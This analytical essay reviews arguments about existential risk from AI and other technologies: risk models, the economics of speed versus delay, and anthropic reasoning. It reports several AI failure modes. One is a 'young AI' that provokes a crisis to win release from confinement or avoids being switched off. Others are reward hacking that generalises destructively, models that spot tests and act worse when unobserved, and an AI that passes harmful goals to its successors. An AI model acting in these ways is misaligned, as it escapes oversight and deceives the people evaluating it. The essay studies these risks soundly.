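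Shovelain and Turchin describe the probability of catastrophe as growing at least double exponentially. In the corrected model, this probability grows only exponentially while it is small, and the chance of survival falls double exponentially. They stopped work on the draft in 2018. When Turchin later posted it online, he wrote that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in accumulated risk still holds, though he now regards AI and warfare with billions of drones as the main dangers.

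In a more extreme version in the same draft, the technology itself becomes more dangerous, and the risk rises from 2% to near certainty in about ten months. It rises this fast because the equation chosen for p, each agent's probability of causing a catastrophe, pushes p above 100% before the end of the third year. The draft includes an unresolved note about whether to cap p at 1, and the ten-month figure is meaningless until that is settled.

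### What the model assumes

The corrected arithmetic still depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the agents are independent. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can build the feared weapon, the total risk levels off at 50%, however many people try. Real agents also share suppliers, laws and police forces, so whatever stops one may stop many others.

Another assumption is that motives stay constant, so that the ten-thousandth agent is as dangerous as the first. By Amodei's argument, newcomers would likely be more dangerous, because access would spread from specialists to people with less to lose. But most new users of a cheap technology want it for ordinary work, so the average p could rise or fall as access spreads.

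The model's most important assumption is that defences never improve. The hazard rate is n × p. If better defences halve p every two years while n doubles every two years, the hazard rate stays constant. If they halve p only every four years, the hazard rate doubles every four years, and the risk takes about 18 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The model can't be used to predict which will happen, because the pace of defence is an input. It is a sound warning about a world in which access spreads and defences don't improve, but it isn't evidence that the real world is like that.

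Shovelain and Turchin themselves point out that the rise could also stop if a smaller disaster halted technical progress before a larger one became possible. They cite W. Wells's estimate that such disasters are two to three times as probable as those that cause extinction. If that ratio held throughout and the first disaster of either kind ended the process, the chance that extinction came first would be between a quarter and a third, instead of approaching 100%.

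Civilisation might never recover even from a smaller disaster, and a permanent collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe. If civilisation did recover, the dangerous technologies would eventually return. Shovelain and Turchin add that if the number of agents grew very quickly, many smaller disasters could strike at once and together amount to a global one.

### AI that is dangerous before it is superintelligent

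The model treats AI as one dangerous technology among several. Turchin (2021) argues elsewhere, in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, that AI could cause a global catastrophe well before it surpasses people at everything. The paper defines "Dangerous AI" as AI powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe, whether or not it is superintelligent. It could act alone, help people design weapons, or form part of a government that already has mass surveillance and nuclear arms. As other technologies improve, causing a catastrophe takes less intelligence, so the threshold for dangerous AI falls even if AI does not improve.

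Turchin put the earliest plausible date, which he defined as a 10% chance, before 2030. One of his five reasons was that several hyperbolic curves of history reach infinity between about 2025 and 2030. Those curves can't date an AI-driven change, so they shouldn't count as evidence for his estimate. He had a better reason for looking at early dates. Engineers who inspect a bridge want to know when it might first collapse, not the average date. Safety work that is ready only by the median date for human-level AI would be too late in half of all cases.

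In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen scenarios by the power of the AI involved. Even AI with narrow abilities could be dangerous, for example as a computer virus that adapts to many kinds of machine. They think an attack on a single kind of system would probably not cause extinction, but an attack on many kinds at once might.

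They expect the risk to peak with what they call "young AI", a system slightly above human level that has begun to improve itself but has not yet gained global power. It would have to act quickly, because its owners could switch it off and rival systems could overtake it. They argue that systems with very different final goals would behave almost identically at this stage, because more power and security help with nearly any goal. Young AI might also have to use cruder methods than a superintelligence would. If it had only a moderate advantage over its opponents, it might need a war to defeat them. If its creators had confined it, it might even start a crisis in the hope that they would release it to help.

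Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the relative probabilities to future work, so the peak is their judgment, not a result. They also assume that AI will pursue goals in a focused way, which Amodei disputes. He argues that people who claim AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument for proof, and he reports that real models have a wide range of humanlike motivations rather than one narrow goal. He worries instead that training is so complicated that some models will turn out destructive for reasons nobody foresaw.

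Despite this disagreement, Amodei also thinks the period when AI surpasses human ability is especially risky. He argues that hidden flaws from training are particularly likely to matter then, because the system can suddenly do many more things, including deceive people. This argument doesn't depend on AI having a drive for power, so it makes the case for a dangerous transition somewhat stronger than the list of scenarios does alone.

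The absence of superintelligence could also be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger regard a superintelligence able to monitor the world as the best chance of controlling mature biotechnology and nanotechnology. Until one exists, thousands of people might have access to dangerous biotechnology, and nothing would be powerful enough to stop them all. This argument is the main support for the premise about missing protection, but it holds only if people can build a superintelligence that would protect them.

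### What self-improvement would add

Ord argues that AI systems that build their successors could make this period more dangerous, because acceleration would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI's abilities would grow faster than research on making it safe, discussion inside the companies, and society's understanding of what was happening.

Acceleration would also make each new model a bigger step up from the last. If a company releases a model every six months and ability doubles every six months, each release is twice as capable as the one before. If ability doubles every month, each release is 64 times as capable. Society would have no chance to see the harm done by models of intermediate ability and prepare for more capable ones.

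The gap in ability between companies would also grow as progress sped up. If ability doubles every six months, a company three months ahead of its rival has a system about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the same three-month lead makes the system about 90 times as capable. Ord expects this to favour a winner-take-all outcome, which would give rivals more reason to race.

Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about a hundred teams will reach general AI within two years of one another, or about one a week. A week might not be long enough for the leader to secure its position, so several systems could take off together in a chaotic struggle. The faster the explosion, the more likely it is to produce Ord's single winner rather than this struggle, though either could be dangerous.

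Ord's last reason is that a single AI with harmful goals could deliberately pass them on to every system built after it. People who discovered the problem later could not simply go back to the latest model, because it would have inherited the same goals.

All of these dangers grow with the size of the acceleration. If the pace at one company doubles once, releases and leads become somewhat larger, but not 64 or 90 times larger. These dangers are reasons to fear an explosion if it happens, but they don't make one more likely.

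### Can protection keep up?

AI could speed up defence too, because a system that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that needs to fix it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber ability. It described increasingly capable models as able both to strengthen defences and to enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

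In claiming that risks would outpace protection, Ord cites two researchers whose main message is more hopeful. Their *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people can speed up the arrival of particular uses of AI, such as forecasting, monitoring treaties, detecting new diseases and research on AI safety. Companies will build the most profitable tools quickly without help, but others might arrive many months or even years earlier if someone prepared the data and software for them.

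Small changes in timing could matter a lot. If an AI that can help design a new virus arrives in March and an AI that screens for such viruses arrives in June, the world is exposed for three months. If the screening AI arrives four months earlier, there is no gap. Forethought also points out that one group can usually speed up a protective tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take broad agreement.

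Even with defensive tools, people may remain unprotected. AI may find a flaw in minutes, but somebody still has to install the fix on every affected machine, and many organisations are slow to do so. Such bottlenecks limit defence as well as AI research. Attackers also face slow steps, especially in biology, where they must work with physical materials and may fail repeatedly.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. Amodei sees at least some hope that cyber defence could keep up with attack, or even get ahead, if people invest in it. He is more pessimistic about biology, because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people very quickly. Better technology might eventually change this, but he does not count on it.

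Part of the danger comes from defences that people already know how to build but have not put in place. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. Companies could screen such orders without better AI, but no federal rule in the United States requires them to. The hazard rate is therefore less certain to rise than Shovelain and Turchin's equation implies, but the lack of screening also suggests that people will not use protective tools just because they exist.

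### Do weaker systems give enough warning?

If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of each system before a more dangerous one arrives. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this for computer viruses. They say that if viruses with some intelligence appear one by one, antivirus companies may be able to prepare, and people could disconnect the most vulnerable machines. They fear a sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack much more.

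AI developers have already learned from failures in this way. Anthropic trained a version of Claude in settings where it could cheat, but told it not to. Amodei writes that after cheating, Claude concluded it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The company solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome in training because it would help the researchers understand their tests. Few people would have predicted the failure or the remedy from theory. The researchers found both because they had a model capable enough to go wrong in this way but too weak to do serious harm.

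This kind of learning requires visible failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In another experiment, a model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. A more capable model might behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Companies could then release many gradually improving models and learn very little about the failures that matter most.

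A gradual rise in ability helps only if people have time to find, understand and correct a problem before the next release. Today's models arrive months apart and usually resemble the ones before them, so lessons from one often apply to the next. Those lessons would be much less useful if a single release brought a 64-fold jump, because the new system could cause harm in ways that no earlier system could.

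## Does a faster passage raise or lower the total risk?

Even if the last years before a singularity are the most dangerous, passing through them faster could lower the total risk, because that risk also depends on how many such years there are. Whether speed helps depends on the kind of risk.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that if nobody can deflect asteroids, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Transition risk comes once, from going through a change, however long the change takes. Switching on the first superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. Bostrom called this kind "step risk", and the more common name comes from Ord, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment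 risk*.

A faster passage reduces state risk by cutting the number of dangerous years. It may increase transition risk, because it leaves people less time to make the change safe.

Here is an invented example. On the slow route, the world spends 50 years with a state risk of 0.2% a year and then makes a careful transition with a 10% risk. The chance of survival is 0.998^50 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is about 19%. On the fast route, the world waits only 10 years, but the hurried transition carries a 20% risk. The chance of survival is 0.998^10 × 0.8, or 78%, so the total risk is about 22%, and the slow route is slightly safer. A small change in either number reverses the result:

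| State risk per year | Risk of hurried transition | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 0.2% | 15% | 19% | 17% |

The fast route becomes safer if the state risk is above about 0.3% a year, or if haste raises the transition risk to less than 17%, but nobody knows either number that precisely.

Delay lowers the total risk only while it improves safety enough to outweigh the added state risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose that the transition risk starts at 20%, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that the state risk is 0.2% a year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe transition from 80% to 82%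 and adds only 0.2% of state risk. Waiting continues to lower the total risk for about 22 years, by which time the transition risk is down to 2% and the total is about 6%. If safety research achieved nothing, every year of waiting would raise the total risk.

### Why a richer world might be safer

The most developed argument for speed comes from two economists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with pure state risk. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The accumulated hazard is

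H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress, and the chance of survival is e^(−H). If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving twice as fast through a dangerous range halves the hazard accumulated there. For example, 60 years at 0.5% a year give a 26% chance of catastrophe, and 30 years give 14%.

Technological stagnation is the worst choice in this model. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 693 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Going back would not help either. If a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine, the hazard might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

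Speed improves the odds of long-term survival only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason for it to fall, which is that people can give up some consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

δ = c × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and c is a constant. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. If people also halve x, they consume as much as before and the hazard falls to half its original level.

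Whether they make that sacrifice depends on how much they value further consumption. In a poor society, an extra unit of consumption matters a lot and the future is worth less, so the planner in the model keeps x at 1 and lets the hazard rise. Once the society is rich, more consumption adds little and people have good lives to lose, so the planner makes the sacrifice. The hazard therefore rises and then falls as the society grows richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

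In the model, the risk falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and satisfaction approaches an upper limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, a middling estimate from the economic literature, and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 170 years. Civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving for good. The model gives an economic reason to expect the danger to pass, but with these numbers that takes centuries.

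A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation skips ten years of hazard. An extra one-off risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel this gain.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine that possibility by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well, in proportion to (dA/dt)^ζ. The exponent ζ measures how much more dangerous it is to do things at once than one after another. If the level of precaution stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the risk of each advance by 2^(ζ − 1):

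| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on risk per advance |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Halved |
| 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | 41% higher |
| 2 | Doubled |

At ζ = 1, the risk from each new technology does not depend on how fast it arrives, so speeding up development leaves the total risk unchanged, though stopping would lower it. If precautions respond to the danger, speed can lower the risk even when ζ is well above 1, because a planner who faces many risks at once takes more care. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this result relies on one safety measure covering several experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do this, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

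Rapid self-improvement in AI probably belongs in the lower half of the table. Larger jumps between models leave less time to learn from each one, and each extra month gives people a chance to discover a danger before they scale the technology up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) formalizes the second point. People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and if they can't undo its use, going slowly preserves the option to stop.

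A reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the model, objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. This is true of transition risk, but state risk would remain because nuclear weapons and any AI systems already in use would still exist.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A positive safest rate only means that stopping growth isn't the safest choice. The safest rate could still be below today's, and well below the rate during an intelligence explosion. Some readers nevertheless take the finding as an argument for going faster. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, tells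 executives that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for a safest rate below today's, since faster growth increases transition risk whenever the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

The argument for speed also depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the accumulated hazard is finite and civilisation may survive, but if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, it is infinite and catastrophe is certain. An AI-driven acceleration looks more like this case than like balanced growth, because laws and treaties would not speed up as much as the technology.

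Real governments don't behave like the planner either. Carl Shulman, who studies global risks, objected in the same discussion (*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*) that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million on work aimed specifically at reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real effort, since much other spending and regulation also reduces the risk. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion. Such a failure is a serious possibility because several companies and countries are racing to build AI.

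### How much risk is fast growth worth?

A society might accept some danger in return for becoming much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when it should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that the extinction risk is 1% a year, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption at an expected cost equivalent to 6% (1% × 6), so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the gain and the loss are equal, and the planner stops. How soon this happens depends on γ:

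| γ | AI runs for | Consumption ends up | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

At γ = 1, the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone. At γ = 2, the planner accepts almost none of that risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being 55 times as rich. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2%, the first year would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so the planner would never start at either value of γ.

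*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same divide in a model where extinction risk rises with consumption. The planner tolerates very little risk when γ is above 1, however fast the economy would grow, and much more when γ is 1 or below.

An advocate of speed therefore can't freely combine the two economic arguments. The large gamble is justified only if γ is about 1, but at that value Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner never spends enough on safety for civilisation to survive in the long run. At a γ high enough for wealth to make the world safe, wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction.

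Longer lives are a better reason than higher consumption, because a person can enjoy an extra healthy decade as much as the one before. Allowing AI to reduce deaths from other causes greatly raises the risk that Jones's planner will accept. Bostrom takes this much further. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

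(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. The comparison fits because he counts only people who are alive now, all of whom will otherwise die. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Anyone who gives those interests substantial weight would accept a far lower risk, because humanity can continue after everyone alive today dies of old age, but extinction would prevent future generations from existing.

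The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, a high initial risk usually justifies a delay, typically of less than ten years. The delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

### Would the danger fall afterwards?

Hurrying through a dangerous period helps only if a safer one follows. In the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan described such a passage, in which civilisations discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to place limits on it and pass through "the time of perils" or perish. Ord revived the idea in his 2020 book, where he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He agreed with Sagan that the root problem was that people had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise".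 Amodei similarly calls the arrival of powerful AI a "technological adolescence" that humanity has to survive.

How much depends on the later safety is clearest from a calculation in Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Suppose that every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and that every century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

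V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ...] = v × (1 − r) / r

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus V for the rest, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

If humanity faces the same risk of destruction every century, the value of cutting one century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20% per century, the expected future is worth five centuries, so a cut of two percentage points gains a tenth of a century. At 2%, the future is worth fifty centuries, and a cut of a fifth of a point gains the same amount. If the danger is high and permanent, escaping it once mostly delays humanity's destruction a little.

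A short peril followed by safety changes this completely. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. People who survive this century can expect it to be followed by about 800 more, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 2% of about 800, or 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for this case, but his table shows that the larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.) The gain shrinks quickly if the peril lasts longer or the later risk is higher:

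| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

The entries are in centuries' worth of value. People who think that the present is very dangerous and that reducing the danger is overwhelmingly important must therefore also think the danger will end soon and almost completely, as in a 200-fold fall from 20% to 0.1%.

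Thorstad doubts that any of the proposed means could achieve it. He finds the appeal to growing wisdom too vague. Taking it to mean greater unity, he calculates that merging several of the largest nations into one actor would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to that actor as to any one of those nations, since each already contains at least a twentieth of humanity. Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, which are a small part of the risk.

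He considers the economic argument the best of the three. His main objection was that an earlier model treated consumption as the cause of the danger, when most of the risk that worries people comes from technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The 2024 model largely meets this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. He also objected that countries underinvest in safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries and to future people, and this objection still stands.

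### The same event as danger and cure

None of this addresses the remedy that matters most for the singularity hypothesis, which is superintelligent AI itself. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that such AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets the idea aside as too complicated for the paper. His separate case against the singularity would give reason to doubt this remedy, but it would give equal reason to doubt the danger from superintelligence.

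Shulman replied to Thorstad online with reasons to expect risk to become very low within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Local production could let industry recover after a disaster, and with settlements in space, civilisation would survive the loss of any one place. Well-behaved AI could block hostile AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for as long as anyone wanted.

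These reasons describe only what a mature civilisation could do, but they don't have to be certain to matter. Suppose there is an even chance that later risk will be 0.01% per century and an even chance that it will stay at 20%. The first future is worth about 10,000 centuries and the second about four, so the average is about 5,000. Calculating from the average risk of 10% would give only nine. Even a 1% chance of reaching safety makes the future worth about 100 centuries. Doubts like Thorstad's lower the chance of safety, and the future's value falls roughly in proportion, so the doubts have to be very strong to make later safety unimportant.

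Expecting AI to provide the cure also affects which technologies people might want to develop first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the argument that if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the risk from AI, whereas if it comes late, people must first survive other transitions, such as those to advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. For example, three such transitions with a 5% risk each, followed by a careful, late AI transition with a 10% risk, would carry a total risk of 23%. An early AI transition with a 15% risk would be safer if the AI then protected people from the other three. If it didn't, the total risk would be 27%.

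People could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still be in danger. Suppose it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 50% chance of leading to lasting protection, and a 30% chance of leaving people alive but as exposed as before. The chance of surviving the transition is then 80%, but the chance of long-term survival is a little over 50%, because people who remain exposed are unlikely to survive indefinitely. A system strong enough to prevent every disaster could also keep a dictatorship in power forever, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. Speed improves the odds only if it makes lasting protection more likely. The main dangers feared from an intelligence explosion, such as untested systems and a struggle between rivals, threaten that protection as much as they threaten survival.

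Any delay also has to come at the right moment. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers could then study something close to the system they need to make safe, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models why a late pause can be dangerous. A company that stops training stronger models avoids transition risk, but its existing models continue to create state risk.

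Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating all programming to outperforming the top experts at nearly every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that people lose control. A one-year pause at the start cuts this to 40%. The pause adds little danger because the first model is fairly weak, and safety research during the pause makes all the later models less dangerous. But at the end of the 18 months, just running the existing system for a single month would carry a risk of more than 40%.

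Gan took the drop to 40% from the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to match it, so the drop is not evidence that pauses work. The late danger is also an assumption, because Gan makes the hazard rise steeply with ability and attributes half of it to systems that already exist. If developers could keep an almost superintelligent system securely confined, the state risk during a late pause would be small, and Bostrom's timing would be better.

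## Can our place in history show how much danger we face?

Some arguments infer danger, or its timing, from our place in history alone. They start from facts such as the present rate of economic growth, the number of people who lived before us, or the absence of any sign of other civilizations in the galaxy. They don't depend on a model of AI or any other technology, so if they worked, errors in growth curves and risk models would not undermine them.

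### Growth that has to end

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, starts from how unusual present growth is. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years its size, as a multiple of today's, would be

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and light takes far longer than 8,200 years to cross it. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

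Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, and Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already allowed that such an economy was imaginable, but only if life changed far more than it has in all of history. In either case, the familiar growth of a few per cent a year ends within 8,200 years, which is less than the time since farming began.

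Growth could then fade into stagnation, collapse in a catastrophe, or accelerate sharply before it ends. Such an acceleration would be even shorter, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in 20.

None of this gives a date. Karnofsky reports in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that a common reaction was "Call me in a few thousand years". That is a fair response on timing, because if the end of present growth were equally likely to fall in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it falling in this one would be 1.2%. Growth could also end gradually. If the growth rate halved every thousand years, the economy would level off at about three trillion times its present size, far below the limit, and no century would feel very different from the one before. Karnofsky doubts that growth will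 simply fade, but he bases this on Roodman's fitted curve and the prospect of AI, and the number of atoms in the galaxy isn't evidence for either.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", the most dangerous and decisive period humanity will face. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill tested a version of this claim, that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that eventually spreads to the stars. He calls a time influential if a given amount of resources, spent then rather than invested for later, can be expected to do a lot of good.

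MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising even the second figure to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if someone is among that million as if they are not. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three.

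He also finds the claim "fishy". People who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should doubt their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should doubt that it was shuffled. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

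Toby Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord thinks the prior should therefore favour early times. He illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Laplace: if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of roughly one in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance is about one in 20 when measured in lives instead of years.

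MacAskill objected that under this rule the first person ever to live should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever. Starting the count at the invention of farming instead of the first humans also changes the answer from one in 2,000 to about one in 100. Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He also objected that MacAskill's own prior implies extinction in the next century is almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence.

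Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, found a related problem in the arithmetic (Mogensen, 2022, in *The hinge of history hypothesis*). MacAskill gets his tiny number by assuming that humanity has an enormous future, which people who think the present is dangerous doubt. If N is the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come, the right prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, and a few short futures can dominate that average.

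Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion follow. If they are the last, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people. The overall chance that someone alive today is in that group is therefore at least one in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. This is still small, mainly because a million people are a small part of one generation. The chance that the present generation is the most influential one left is at least 10%, because if it is the last, no later generation can be more influential.

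MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his own view, and he uses the same calculation as Karnofsky, crediting it to Robin Hanson. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live within the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over the hundred centuries in those 10,000 years, 10% gives this century a 0.1% chance. In 2019 MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up".

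MacAskill has since moved much closer to the view he criticised. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been comparing forecasts based on broad historical averages with forecasts based on how a particular process works, and that the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He kept no formal score, so this is weak evidence. He also said there was reason to think the next five to ten years unusual because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This argument is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on our place in history.

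The priors in this debate range from one in a million trillion to one in 20, depending on what the philosophers count and when they start counting. Because the range is so wide, any conclusion has to rest almost entirely on specific evidence about technology. Influence is also a poor measure of danger. A generation that faced certain extinction and could do nothing about it would be in the greatest possible danger but, by MacAskill's definition, would have hardly any influence.

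### The Doomsday argument

About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion more are coming, we are among the first ten-trillionth of humanity. Being this early would be an extraordinary coincidence, even without considering how influential we are. According to the Doomsday argument, this coincidence is evidence that far fewer people are coming.

In a simple case, only two futures are possible, and they are equally probable at the outset. In the small one, 200 billion people ever live, and in the large one, 200 trillion. If you are a random member of humanity, your chance of being, say, the 100 billionth person is one in 200 billion in the small future and one in 200 trillion in the large one. The first chance is a thousand times the second, so learning that you are the 100 billionth person should raise your confidence in the small future from 50% to 99.9%.

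The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a version that does not require listing possible futures. If we observe a process at a random point in its life, there is an even chance that less than half of it is over, and so that it will last at least as long again. For humanity, this means an even chance that fewer than 100 billion people will be born from now on. At about 130 million births a year, 100 billion births would take roughly 770 years. The chance that the last human is born within a century is about 12%.

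One way to resist the argument is to add the self-indication assumption, which MacAskill accepts. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence for worlds with more people, in proportion to their number. In the example, the large world starts with a thousandfold advantage, and learning your place in the order removes exactly that advantage, leaving the two futures equally probable. The drawback is that anyone who accepts this assumption must be almost certain, before making any observations, that the universe contains a vast number of people. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is worse, and measuring the world's dangers would not settle the disagreement.

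### Where in the history of AI research are we?

Turchin applied this reasoning to AI research, which he dates from 1951. The field was 67 years old in 2018, so Gott's formula gave an even chance that it would end with the creation of AI by 2085. But this assumes that someone is equally likely to ask the question in any year, and far more people were asking it in 2018 than in 1951.

Suppose that 1,000 people study a subject in its first decade, 2,000 in the second, then 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, after which the subject comes to an end. Of the 31,000 people who ever studied it, 16,000 did so in the last decade. A randomly chosen one is therefore more likely than not to be within ten years of the end. In general, if the number of people doubles every D years until the end, the chance that a random one has more than x years left is

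2^(−x/D)

The chance that the end has not yet come is 50% after the number of observers doubles once and 10% after about 3.3 doublings. Turchin writes in the abstract of his 2021 version that the number of "qualified observers" doubles every 5 to 10 years, which would put the end about a decade away, around 2030.

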